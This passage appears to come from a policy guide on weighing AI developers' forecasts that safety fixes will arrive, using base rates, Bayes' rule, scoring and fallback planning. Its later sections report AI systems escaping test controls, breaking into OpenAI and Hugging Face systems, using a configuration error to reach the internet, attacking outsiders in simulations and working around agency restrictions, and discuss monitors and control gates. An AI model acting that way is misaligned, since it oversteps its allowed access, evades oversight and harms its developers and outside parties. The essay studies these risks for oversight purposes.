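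This advantage is largest when success depends on effort. A developer can double the number of engineers repairing known software faults, but it can't ensure that someone will have a new idea. Inside information doesn't always settle the question either. Sarma and colleagues point out that even people with the same employer, background and evidence can disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, much as Leike and Hubinger disagree about alignment. The official should therefore ask the developer what it knows that outsiders don't, and ask to see that information, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. A forecast that rests on an unpublished result becomes much more credible once an independent expert has examined it.

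### Which insider to ask

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how closeness to a technology affects confidence in it. The people who produce the knowledge, such as engineers who test missile guidance, are fairly uncertain because they have seen the awkward results and the approximations. Managers and users who are committed to the technology but don't do the testing are the least uncertain. People who distrust the technology or favour a rival are the most uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore has a trough where the committed managers and users are.

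The people most certain that the developer will solve the problem probably include its sales staff, some of its executives and the agency's own enthusiasts for automation. These are also the people the official is most likely to meet. The engineers who read the logs of failed runs may be much less sure, and the official should ask to speak to them without their managers present.

The pattern has exceptions. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen spent time with climate modellers and found that they were sometimes less able to see their models' shortcomings than other scientists who used the models. It was also hard to separate producers from users, because many groups had built parts of each model. The Google results don't fit the trough neatly either, because the people closest to a project were more optimistic about it than their experienced colleagues.

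The two findings may differ because the questions were different. MacKenzie wrote about how far people trust a technology's performance, while the Google employees were betting on their own deadlines. If so, the official should ask the engineers on the project what still goes wrong, and their experienced colleagues on other teams when those problems will be fixed.

### Why free statements carry little information

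The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much an interested party can communicate through cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty and that nobody can check. Their model applies to the official if we make a few simplifying assumptions. The developer knows the true chance of a fix, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The official wants to rely on the fix exactly as much as that chance justifies, while the developer wants the official to rely on it by 10 percentage points more.

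If the official believed every number, a developer who knew the chance was 60% would say 70%. The official would learn to subtract 10, the developer would then say 80%, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing. But the developer can still convey something with two vague messages:

- "Unlikely" means a chance below 30%, and the official treats it as 15%, the middle of that range.
- "Likely" means a chance above 30%, and the official treats it as 65%.

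A developer who knows that the chance is 20% would like the official to act on 30%. Saying "unlikely" leads the official to act on 15%, which is 15 points too low for the developer, and saying "likely" leads the official to act on 65%, which is 35 points too high, so the developer prefers the honest message. The boundary is at 30% because the two messages are equally good for the developer there. With these assumptions, no larger set of messages would stay honest. If the developer wanted the official to act on a figure at least 25 points above the true chance, the official would learn nothing from anything the developer said.

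Real developers have reputations and consciences, and they will need to sell to the agency again. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang found in 2006 that people in laboratory versions of this game tell the truth more often than the theory predicts. The model is still a good reason not to treat an unsupported "80%" as more precise than "likely".

### Statements that cost something

A forecast is more informative if making it would be against the interests of someone who didn't believe it. The signals below are ordered roughly from least to most informative.

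| Signal | What it costs the speaker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interview remark | Almost nothing | Altman's answer about hallucinations in New Delhi |
| Dated public goal | Some embarrassment if missed | Anthropic's safety roadmap |
| Bet | The stake and a public defeat if lost | The $25,000 that Marcus offered to bet against Suleyman |
| Binding commitment | Money or permission if broken | A contract with a penalty for a late fix |
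| Statement against interest | Sales or standing if people believe it | OpenAI's view that a complete solution to prompt injection is unlikely |

The size of the cost matters as much as the type. Losing $25,000 would hardly trouble the head of a large AI company, though losing in public might. A penalty can be large enough to reveal what the developer believes. Suppose a contract with the agency would bring the developer a profit of $10 million, but the developer would have to pay $40 million if the fix failed the agreed test on December 1, 2028. If *p* is the developer's own probability of success, signing pays on average only if

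10 > 40 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above 75%. A developer who privately thought the chance was 50% would expect to lose $10 million and should refuse. A company desperate for cash might sign anyway, and a large penalty also gives the developer a reason to hide failures, so an evaluator paid by the agency should run the test.

A commitment that a company can rewrite by itself is closer to a public goal than to a binding promise. In 2026, Anthropic replaced its original promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, even though that promise had looked binding in 2023.

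Statements against interest can be very informative even when the speaker sacrifices nothing by making them, because a liar would normally lie in the other direction. Wachs's planners gained nothing by admitting that they had manipulated their forecasts. But the official has to be sure what the speaker's interest is. Harrington and colleagues mention that the chemical company du Pont took a seemingly enlightened view of rules against CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, while holding patents on promising substitutes. An AI company that calls its own technology dangerous may lose some customers but gain rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. OpenAI's statement about prompt injection could also protect the company from blame when an attack succeeds.

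The developer's own behaviour is also evidence of whether it believes its forecast, and the official can simply ask about it. If the developer really expects its agents to stop working around restrictions by the end of 2028, it should plan to monitor the agents it uses itself less after that. If its 2029 budget still includes a full monitoring team, the people who set that budget are not relying on the forecast, and the official has little reason to rely on it more than they do.

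### Choosing between experts who disagree

Suppose the developer's head of safety gives the fix an 80% chance, a university researcher gives it 20%, and the official can't follow the technical argument. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use in such cases.

1. **The arguments.** The official may not be able to judge the claims themselves, but can see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If the researcher says the tests are too easy and the head of safety only repeats the test scores, that counts against the 80%. Fluency is a poor guide, because some people are simply better at debating.

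2. **Agreement from other experts.** Extra supporters add weight only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Twenty of the developer's engineers who have all seen the same internal presentation may be worth little more than one.

3. **The judgement of people who assess experts.** Degrees, posts and professional reputation all count here. In this case both experts probably have excellent credentials, so the official won't learn much from comparing them.

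4. **Interests and biases.** The head of safety gains from a hopeful forecast. The researcher may gain from a gloomy one, for example by winning a grant to study the problem. Goldman also warns that a whole community can share a bias, in which case agreement within it would not reveal the error.

5. **Track records.** Goldman thought these might be the best evidence a layperson can get. Someone who knows no astronomy can't check the theory behind a predicted eclipse, but can look up on the day.

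Many AI experts have no scored forecasts about safety problems, so the official may have to create a record. The official can ask both experts to predict the workaround rate in the developer's next two releases, as measured by the agency's own test, and to give a probability for each prediction. Two results won't show who is better calibrated, but they would be the first forecasts from either expert that the official had checked personally. If an expert refuses to predict the next release, that is some evidence about how much to trust their forecast for 2028.

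## Turning the evidence into a probability

The official now has a base rate, the developer's forecast, some test results and a view of the developer's motives. To plan, the agency needs to combine these into one probability that the fix will arrive by December 1, 2028, which the official can calculate with Bayes' rule. The inputs below are invented to show how the method works and how far each one moves the answer, so the results are not estimates for any real developer.

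### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or about 0.176. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the form that is easiest to use by hand:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. The official converts the odds back to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds.

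Suppose developers solve 15% of problems like this one within two years, so the prior odds of a fix are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176. Suppose also that a developer would announce success ahead of time with probability 0.9 if the fix were coming and 0.6 if it were not, since hope and the desire for sales both encourage announcements. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. An announcement therefore raises the odds to 0.176 × 1.5 = 0.265, and the probability from 15% to about 21%.

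In this calculation, the official treats the fact that the developer gave a figure of 80% as evidence, rather than using the figure as a probability, and asks how often developers give such figures when no fix is coming.

Evidence counts for more when the developer stands to lose money if the forecast is wrong. Suppose a developer is asked to agree to pay a large penalty if a fix is late, with an outside evaluator running the test. The probability that the developer agrees is 0.6 if the fix is coming and 0.15 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, which raises the estimate to about 41%. The table shows the results for 2,000 imaginary problems under the same assumptions, plus the assumption that every developer who accepts the penalty has also announced the fix.

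| What the developer does | Fix arrives | No fix | Share with a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces it and accepts the penalty | 180 | 255 | 41% |
| Announces it and refuses the penalty | 90 | 765 | 11% |
| Announces nothing | 30 | 680 | 4% |
| All problems | 300 | 1,700 | 15% |

Asking the developer to accept the penalty is therefore useful even if it refuses, because a refusal lowers the estimate from 21% to 11%, which is below the base rate. The table also shows why the official should not multiply the two ratios, which would give 6 and an estimate of 51%. Every developer that accepts the penalty has also made the announcement, so the announcement adds no information once the official knows that the developer has accepted.

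More than half of the developers who accept the penalty still fail. Accepting it is evidence that a developer is sincere, but sincere developers can still miss deadlines. To justify a probability much above 41%, the official needs evidence about the problem itself, such as a low rate of workarounds on the agency's own tasks.

The 15% has to be the share of all such problems that developers solve, whether or not anyone promised a solution. If the official's reference class consists of past promises, its base rate, which is 270 out of 1,290 (21%) in the table, already accounts for the promise. Multiplying that rate by 1.5 would count the promise twice.

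### Several statements from one source

Suppose the developer's chief executive, its head of safety and two engineers all forecast the fix, and the company blog publishes the same forecast. If the official gives each of the five statements a ratio of 1.5 and multiplies them, the combined ratio is 7.6 and the probability rises to 57%. But if all five repeat one internal estimate, they count as a single piece of evidence, and the probability is still 21%.

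The likelihood ratio for a second statement should take the first as given. Among close colleagues, this makes dissent much more informative than agreement. Suppose the head of safety would back the chief executive in public with probability 0.98 if the fix were coming and 0.95 if it were not. Support then has a ratio of 1.03 and barely changes the estimate, while a refusal has a ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.4 and cuts it from 21% to about 10%.

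Statements from different companies can also depend on the same assumption. If three developers rely on the same training method and it fails on long tasks, all three forecasts will be wrong. Sarma and colleagues add that AI laboratories and forecasters share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated even when they work separately.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, *n* sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, *c*. Then

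equivalent number of independent sources = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *c*)

Ten experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones. This agrees with a rule of thumb from INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that ten similar experts may be worth two or three independent ones. Recruiting more hardly helps, because at that correlation even a thousand are worth only 3.3.

The formula is for numerical estimates, such as the number of months until a fix, but it can serve as a rough guide for announcements. If the three developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their announcements count as one and a half independent announcements. The combined ratio is then 1.5 to the power of 1.5, or about 1.8, and the estimate is 24%. Treating all three announcements as independent would give 37%.

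The right way to combine experts' probabilities depends on whether the experts relied on the same evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If each started from even odds and has separate evidence, the combined estimate is about 4%, lower than either, because each has independently found reasons to doubt that a catastrophe will happen. If they have read the same articles, the combined estimate should fall between 15% and 20%. An official who consults two experts needs to ask what each has read and what probability each would have given before reading it.

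### When time passes without a fix

The official will also have to lower the estimate if time passes without success. Suppose an approach has a 40% chance of working within four years, with success equally likely in each year, and the first two years pass without success. The chance of seeing no success by now was 50% if the approach was going to work within the four years, and 100% if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5, which lowers the odds from 0.67 to 0.33 and the chance of success by year four to 25%.

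Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, worked out the general formula. If *p* is the original chance, *n* the number of years and *i* the years already gone, then

remaining chance = *p* × (*n* − *i*) ÷ (*n* − *i* × *p*)

| Years without success | Chance of success by year four | Chance of success in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% |
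| 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. After two years, the developer can tell the official that a breakthrough in the coming year is more likely than ever, a critic can reply that the project's overall chance of success is the lowest it has been, and both will be right.

People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems of this type, about a letter that was probably in one of eight desk drawers and a late bus that might have stopped running. None got a full set of numbers right, and only 12 got both directions right. Many kept the original figure however many drawers turned out to be empty. A developer who still says 40% after two years without success is making this mistake. Other students took off a fixed amount for each empty drawer. A critic who likewise deducts ten points a year arrives at 20%, which is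 too low.

The 25% assumes that success is equally likely in each year. The developer might reasonably say that its method needs a model it won't finish training until the third year. If only a tenth of the chance of success fell in the first two years, two years without success would lower the estimate from 40% to 38%. If four fifths of the chance fell in those years, the estimate would drop to 12%. The official should therefore get the expected schedule in writing at the start, because a developer that has gone two years without success can say afterwards that it was due near the end. If the developer moves the deadline to year six, that is a new forecast, and the four-year calculation doesn't cover the extra years.

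### Which inputs matter most

The next table repeats the first calculation with other base rates.

| Base rate | After the announcement (ratio 1.5) | After accepting the penalty (ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 17% |
| 15% | 21% | 41% |
| 30% | 39% | 63% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |

The base rate affects the estimate more than anything the developer announces. Raising the base rate from 5% to 30% increases the estimate after an announcement from 7% to 39%, while ignoring the announcement would only lower the official's estimate from 21% to 15%. Finding more past cases is therefore a better use of time than studying the exact wording of a press release.

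The 0.6, the chance of an announcement when no fix is coming, matters more than the 0.9. If the official raises the 0.9 to its maximum of 1, the estimate only goes from 21% to 23%. But if the 0.6 falls to 0.2, because this developer rarely promises what it can't deliver, the estimate rises to 44%. An announcement from such a company is slightly stronger evidence than the penalty in the original example.

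The official can also work backwards to find what evidence would justify the developer's 80%. Starting from 15%, the evidence would need a ratio of about 23. A forecast or contract is unlikely to be that informative, but a test result might be. Suppose a trial version of the fix passes the agency's own test in 70% of cases where the final version later succeeds, and in 3% of cases where it doesn't. A pass would then have a ratio of about 23, and the official could accept the 80%. If half of all such problems were solved within two years, the penalty alone would justify the 80%. A developer who thinks the official's answer is too low can therefore argue for a different base rate or offer better evidence, and both sides will know which of the two they are discussing.

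### Scoring the forecast afterwards

In December 2028 the evaluator will report whether the agents met the criterion, and the official can score everyone's forecast with the Brier score, the squared-error measure that Benjamin and colleagues applied to the clinical trial leaders. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something they didn't believe. If the true probability is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the average score over many such cases is

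*p* × (1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first part comes from chance, and nobody can reduce it. The second part is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the best strategy is to state one's honest probability. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an example of ten rain forecasts that scored 0.19. It rained 30% of the time, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier added the errors for rain and for no rain, so these scores are twice what they would be on the scale used here.

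If the fix has not arrived, the official's 21% will score 0.04 and the developer's 80% will score 0.64. If it has, the official will score 0.62 and the developer 0.04. Either way, one of them will look much worse, but a single result is very little evidence about who forecasts better.

Even a hundred results may not show which of two forecasters is better. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated 100-question contests between two forecasters, one whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points and one whose probabilities were typically off by 15. The better forecaster won only about three quarters of the time. In a simulation from *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time after 100 questions. Both simulations used unrelated questions, and related questions would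 be even less informative.

Choosing the best forecaster from a crowd is riskier. When Aldous simulated 300 contestants, some of them almost perfect, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while a few of the many weaker ones were lucky enough to beat them. The effect may be smaller in practice, because real forecasters share more of their errors than this model assumes. It is still a good reason to be careful with an expert who became famous for one correct prediction about AI.

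Developers have published far fewer than a hundred forecasts that anyone could score like this, and Anthropic's roadmap expresses confidence only in words. Suppose a developer gave five forecasts of 80% and only three came true. A perfectly calibrated developer would do that badly or worse about 26% of the time, so the official could conclude almost nothing. If only five of ten such forecasts came true, the figure would be 3%, and the official would have good reason to distrust the developer's next 80% forecast.

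These calculations assume that each forecast could succeed or fail independently. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, seven of the 15 numerical ones were about computing power. Using a simple average, progress was 75% of the predicted pace. It was 58% to 66% when the predictions were first averaged within each subject, so that computing power did not dominate. If a developer's forecasts about five failures all depend on one new training method, they are closer to one forecast than to five.

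The official can get a longer record by asking the developer to attach a probability to every fix it promises the agency, including small ones. The developer's calibration on minor faults may not carry over to hard research problems, but the record would at least show whether it delivers about 80% of the fixes to which it gives an 80% chance.

### Problems with no precedent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that calculations like these should not guide policy at all. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, such as an insurer's records of similar drivers, or with a reliable theory, such as an astronomer's model of asteroid impacts. Neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, so they regard the estimates as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also point out that people give a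 number more authority than the same guess in words. A government that imposes burdens on its citizens has to be able to explain its reasons, and it can't do that with a bare guess.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about forecasts of extinction, and they accept that novelty is a matter of degree. The agency's problem is much less novel, because developers have promised to fix many faults in their software, including some in AI agents, and the official can count how many they fixed on time. The calculation also provides the sort of explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, because anyone who doubts the 21% can see which input to dispute. They also object that scoring can't detect people who exaggerate tiny probabilities. They estimate that it could take around a trillion forecasts to show with the Brier score that someone who never goes below 1% is worse than a perfect forecaster. This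 hardly matters for a forecast of 21%, though it does for a one-in-a-million disaster.

The charge of false precision is harder to answer, because "21%" looks like a measurement but is calculated from guesses (the 15%, the 0.9 and the 0.6). The official should therefore report a range. If the base rate could be anything from 5% to 30%, and the ratio for the announcement anything from 1 to 1.67, the probability is between 5% and 42%. This range is wide, but it excludes the developer's 80%, and that may be all the official needs to know.

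A range can also show how much information is missing. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, depending on the hidden sides. An estimate based only on the visible sides would be one in three. The official can treat past cases in the same way. If two of 20 similar problems were solved within two years, ten were not, and nobody can find out what happened with the other eight, the base rate in that group is between 10% and 50%. Reporting only the 17% from the 12 known cases would hide that uncertainty.

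Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. Their answers would distinguish a developer who has little evidence either way from one who has strong evidence on both sides, even though both could give the same probability. Lohn admits that the rules for combining such answers sometimes give strange results, and that the answers are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable".

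Years of failure to solve a problem are some evidence that it won't be solved soon. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). Before the first attempt this gives 50%, whether an attempt means a year's work or an afternoon's, which is far too high for a hard problem. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* instead has the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first attempt, then lower it with each failure. But that choice largely determines the answer. In a simple version of the method, a forecaster who starts with a one-in-three chance of success in the first year would, after five failed years, give a 22% chance of success in the next two. Starting with one in fifty would give 4%.

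The reply to the critics is weaker here, because the limits of a range are also guesses. No calculation can prove that the true base rate lies between 5% and 30%, and for truly new problems, sensible people will choose very different limits. When Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several reference classes for the chance that AI takes control of the resources people now hold, the answers ranged from 5% to 60%. A forecast that someone will learn to align superintelligence by a certain year has the same problem. If the two ends of a forecast's range would justify opposite decisions, narrowing the range by argument would only hide the guesswork. In that case, the official needs a plan that would be acceptable at either end.

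## Planning when the forecast may be wrong

The developer puts the chance of a fix by December 1, 2028, at 80%. The official's estimate is 21% after the announcement, or 41% if the developer also accepts the penalty. This disagreement matters only if different figures would lead the agency to act differently.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Suppose a fallback costs *C* and would completely prevent a loss *L*, which happens only if the fix doesn't arrive. Let *p* be the chance that it does. If the agency funds the fallback, it pays *C* whatever happens. If it doesn't, it loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*, so its average loss is (1 − *p*) × *L*. Funding is the cheaper choice when

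*C* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *C* ÷ *L*

If the fallback costs $10 million and the loss would be $100 million, the official should fund the fallback whenever the chance of a solution is below 90%. That includes 21%, 41% and even the developer's 80%. If the fallback costs $70 million, the threshold drops to 30%, so the official should fund it at 21% but not at 41% or 80%. The decision then depends on how much the official discounts the developer's forecast.

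Often nobody knows *L* well, so it helps to ask how large the loss would have to be to justify the spending. The monitoring team costs $40 million. With an 80% chance of a solution, the team is worth hiring if the loss would be more than $200 million (40 ÷ 0.2). At 21%, the threshold falls to about $51 million (40 ÷ 0.79). The official and the developer therefore need to settle their disagreement only if the loss lies between those two amounts. If a leak of benefit records would cost half a billion dollars, they can hire the team without agreeing on the forecast. The official's range of 5% to 42% matters even less, because it only moves the break-even loss from $42 million to $69 million.

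The rule assumes that the fallback is useless if the fix arrives, but the monitoring team would still have six months of useful work before then. If those months would prevent an average loss of *B*, the line becomes

*p* < (*L* − *C*) ÷ (*L* − *B*)

With the $70 million fallback and a *B* of $20 million, the line rises from 30% to 37.5%.

The official may also be able to reduce *L* cheaply before buying anything. If each agent can open only the record it is working on, one bad workaround exposes one person instead of millions. If this cut the loss from $100 million to $20 million, the $10 million fallback would be worth buying only if the chance that the problem will be solved were below 50%, rather than below 90%. Someone who believed the developer's forecast of 80% could then reasonably do without the fallback.

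### Partial protection and irreversible losses

Most fallbacks prevent only part of the loss. If the share prevented is *s*, the line is

*p* < 1 − *C* ÷ (*s* × *L*)

A $10 million team that would prevent only half of a $100 million loss is worth funding if the chance that the problem will be solved without it is below 80%, instead of 90%. A $70 million team that would prevent four fifths of the loss is worth funding only if that chance is below 12.5%, so the official's 21% no longer justifies it.

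The official must estimate *s* assuming the fix has failed, because that is when the agency will need the team. A monitoring model from the same developer, trained in the same way as the agents, might catch 90% of workarounds in ordinary tests, but whatever defeated the fix could also defeat the monitor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models, so that protection grows along with capability. Relying on models to monitor other models may be unavoidable, since people can't read millions of logs. The agency could still use a monitor from a different company and have its own staff read a random sample of the logs.

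The rule also treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million as equal to a certain loss of $10 million. That is reasonable for an agency that faces many such risks and can recover from any of them. If an agent pays the wrong person, the agency can pay the right one and try to get the money back, but it can't make published medical details private again. The official can give irreversible losses extra weight. Counting the loss double would move the line for the $70 million fallback from 30% to 65%, so an estimate of 41% would justify the fallback. The developer has no special authority on how much extra weight to give, because that is a question about values.

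When a loss is reversible, the agency can also start without a fallback and buy one after the first small failures, but an irreversible loss may come with the first failure. The official can sometimes pay to postpone the decision instead. At a 41% chance that the fix arrives, the $70 million fallback costs more than the $59 million average loss from doing without it. If the agency spent $5 million now on contracts and a few core staff, it might be able to wait for the developer's next test results and still complete the team in time, for another $65 million. If those results showed for certain whether the fix was coming, the average cost would be 5 + 0.59 × 65, or about $43 million. Real results would be less conclusive and the saving smaller, but paying to shorten the time needed to set up a fallback is often worthwhile.

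### The repository that never opened

For about thirty years, the United States based part of its nuclear safety policy on a forecast that the problem of waste disposal would be solved. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and the government planned to bury it deep underground. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it would stop licensing reactors if it lost reasonable confidence that someone would eventually dispose of the waste safely. Two years later a federal court told it to consider whether a solution would exist by 2007–2009, when the licences of the plants in the case would expire. In its Waste Confidence decision of 1984, the commission found reasonable assurance that one would. It then revised the forecast several times.

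| Year | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could stay in storage after a reactor's licence ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | No date in the rule | Studied for 60 years, 160 years and for ever |

The NRC moved the date back by about sixteen years and then replaced it with "when necessary", which could not be proved false because it set no deadline. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987, but Nevada fought the project, and the Obama administration tried to withdraw the licence application in 2010. The forecast depended on both engineering and political consent, and the NRC did not control either of them.

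New York and other states, a Native American community and several environmental groups sued. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), a federal appeals court threw out the 2010 decision. It ruled that the NRC should have examined what would happen if nobody ever built a repository, and that it had not properly assessed leaks and fires in the pools where plants keep spent fuel. The judges wrote that the NRC apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". They did not rule that the forecast was wrong or that storage was unsafe. American environmental law requires an agency to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which are the *p* and *L* of the fallback rule. The NRC had used its confidence that the harm was unlikely to avoid studying how bad it would be.

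For about two years, the commission stopped issuing licences that depended on the decision while it did the missing work. Its 2014 study considered a case in which no repository ever opens and workers move the fuel into new containers about once a century. It found that most environmental effects would be small. The commission's chair, Allison Macfarlane, objected to the assumption that institutions would look after the fuel for ever. A court upheld the study in 2016.

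Although the forecast was wrong, the fallback worked. Plants moved older fuel from pools into steel and concrete casks, which have no record of harming the public. The government has paid power companies more than $10 billion for failing to collect the fuel as promised, a large cost but not a disastrous one. AI agencies may be less fortunate, because next year's agents will be able to do things that this year's can't, whereas spent fuel stays where workers put it.

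The official can do a small version of the 2014 study by writing one page on how the agency would operate in 2029 and in 2035 if the agents still worked around their restrictions. The agents might, for example, draft decisions for people to approve. If the agency would find that arrangement acceptable, it can tolerate the forecast being wrong.

### Gates, dates and the cost of waiting

A date-based plan would have the agency stop checking its agents' decisions by hand on December 1, 2028, while a gate-based plan would have it stop once the evaluator had found a workaround rate below 1 in 10,000. If the fix arrives on time, both plans end the checks at about the same time. If it is three years late, the date-based plan leaves claimants unprotected for three years, while the gate-based plan requires the agency to keep checking for three more years. A gate therefore shifts the burden of a bad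 forecast away from the people the failure would hurt.

The company that controls the gate may be unwilling to accept that burden. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready, but Williams and Freund show that it had already weakened the commitment. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections.

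Under the 2026 revision, Anthropic also promises weaker protections by default, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It had previously promised strong protections and reserved the right to weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Protection against theft of its models by foreign governments, for instance, has become a recommendation to the whole industry. The company still promises to keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, to publish a risk report every three to six months, and to make a serious effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at comparable cost. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That freedom is useful, but no stated evidence would oblige the company to use it.

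Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead and would cost it the ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they list several replies to the company:

- A pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. A report that admits a high risk and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect.
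- Eleven other companies have adopted similar policies, and some may copy the weaker commitments without copying the risk reports.
- If no company can afford to act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind them all.
- It could have made more promises that cost little, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

They also considered what would have happened if Anthropic had kept its commitment and later used the escape clause. The company would have had an incentive to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot.

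The agency's gate is easier to keep because the agency can keep working while it is closed. People can check the claims, though this is slow and expensive. Anthropic would have had to stop its main business while its competitors continued. Before adopting a gate, a planner should work out what would be lost by keeping it closed and who would bear the loss. An inexpensive fallback reduces that loss and makes the gate more credible. If the loss comes from competitors continuing, only a rule that also applies to those competitors will remove it.

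Gates also need a test that gives a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It took the cautious option of publishing a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, but it still had an incentive to judge that the model had not crossed the threshold.

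### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", although many other people's plans depend on a forecast that it will. OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on systems it could not safeguard well enough.

OpenAI had already stopped some work that summer. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models running with reduced safeguards escaped their controls. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it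 collected evidence from smaller runs.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false, it expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. This estimate is useful because developers seldom publish what their fallbacks cost.

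The next pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. It came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November OpenAI reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a model has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

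The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop valuable work for a week or two. They are weaker evidence that it would wait a year for a missing solution, because both pauses followed incidents and the company expected to fix the faults quickly.

OpenAI's figures also show how work can shift to other models when one is restricted. On August 7 it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence of dangerous hacking skills. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. The restriction did its job if the other models are much safer, but it gained less time than the 59.2% suggests if researchers can use them to develop the next dangerous model. Restrictions are harder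 to get around when they apply to a level of capability rather than a named model.

Anthropic did not pause. It argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but outsiders would need comparable tests of both companies' models to tell whether Anthropic had better safeguards or a lower standard for going ahead.

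OpenAI wants to base such decisions on safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries already use them. In a safety case for the agency, the claim might be that agents can safely change a claimant's address without a person checking. The evidence could include 30,000 tasks without a workaround, a software lock on all other records, and a trial in which staff tried to trick the agents. The developer's forecast for 2028 would not belong in this argument because it isn't evidence about the agents in use today.

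OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. An airline can learn from decades of flights by similar aircraft, but a safety case for one AI model may be of little use in judging the next. Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 8% for an earlier Claude model. The agency should therefore require a new safety case before each upgrade.

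### Leaving the problem to AI researchers

The plan to have AI systems do alignment research depends more heavily than any other plan in AI safety on a forecast that problems will be solved. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that people could check the work of an AI system that does research at their own level, because the work is in their own field, and that such a system could solve alignment if people could eventually have solved it themselves. Leike also expects the change to be gradual, which would let developers adjust their safeguards as they go.

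By the end of 2025, Claude was already writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and reading most of the records of model behaviour. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The poll is good evidence that the tools are useful, but weaker evidence about whether anyone could trust them to decide what to study or what a result means.

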